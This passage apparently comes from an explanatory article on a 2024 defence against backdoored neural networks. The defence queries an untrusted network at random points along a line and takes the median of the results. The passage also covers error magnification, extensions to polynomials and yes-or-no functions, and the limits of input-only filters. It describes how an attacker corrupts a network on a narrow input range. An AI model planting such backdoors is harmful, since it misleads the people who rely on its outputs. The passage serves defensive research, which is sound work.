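The 2024 method queries the network at random points rather than near the input. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1 for every x between 0 and 10, and a network gets this right except between 2.9 and 3.1, where it answers 100. To find the answer for x = 3, a user queries the network at two random points, say 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The line through these answers gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. She repeats this with new random points and takes the median, which works because each point has only a 2% chance of landing in the corrupted range.

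With more variables, the user chooses two points on a line through her input so that each point by itself looks like a random ordinary input. To corrupt her result reliably, the attacker would have to make the network wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal.

However, this method magnifies small errors. If the network outputs 17.1 at x = 8 and 18.9 at x = 9, each output is off by 0.1, but the line through them gives 8.1 at x = 3 instead of 7. With n variables, the basic method guarantees a final error of at most δ if the network's error is below δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, the network's error would have to be about three million times smaller than the final error the user will accept. An improved version reduces this growth when the noise in the correct answers is random rather than malicious.

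Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for functions of many yes-or-no variables, such as short decision trees, that depend mainly on a few patterns. In the yes-or-no case, the defender uses the untrusted network only to find which patterns matter, then measures their weights on trusted data. This produces a complete replacement network whose behaviour is practically independent of the attacker's choices. They also show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

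A filter that works only on inputs can't provide these guarantees, because it passes one repaired input to the network and uses whatever output comes back. The 2024 methods need many outputs, often for inputs far from the original, and a known rule for combining them. In the example, a straight line provides that rule, but there is no comparable rule for using the network's outputs on other photographs to work out whether a given photograph shows a stop sign. For linear functions, where the guarantee is clearest, the user could also learn the function without the untrusted network, from roughly n labelled examples if the noise is low.
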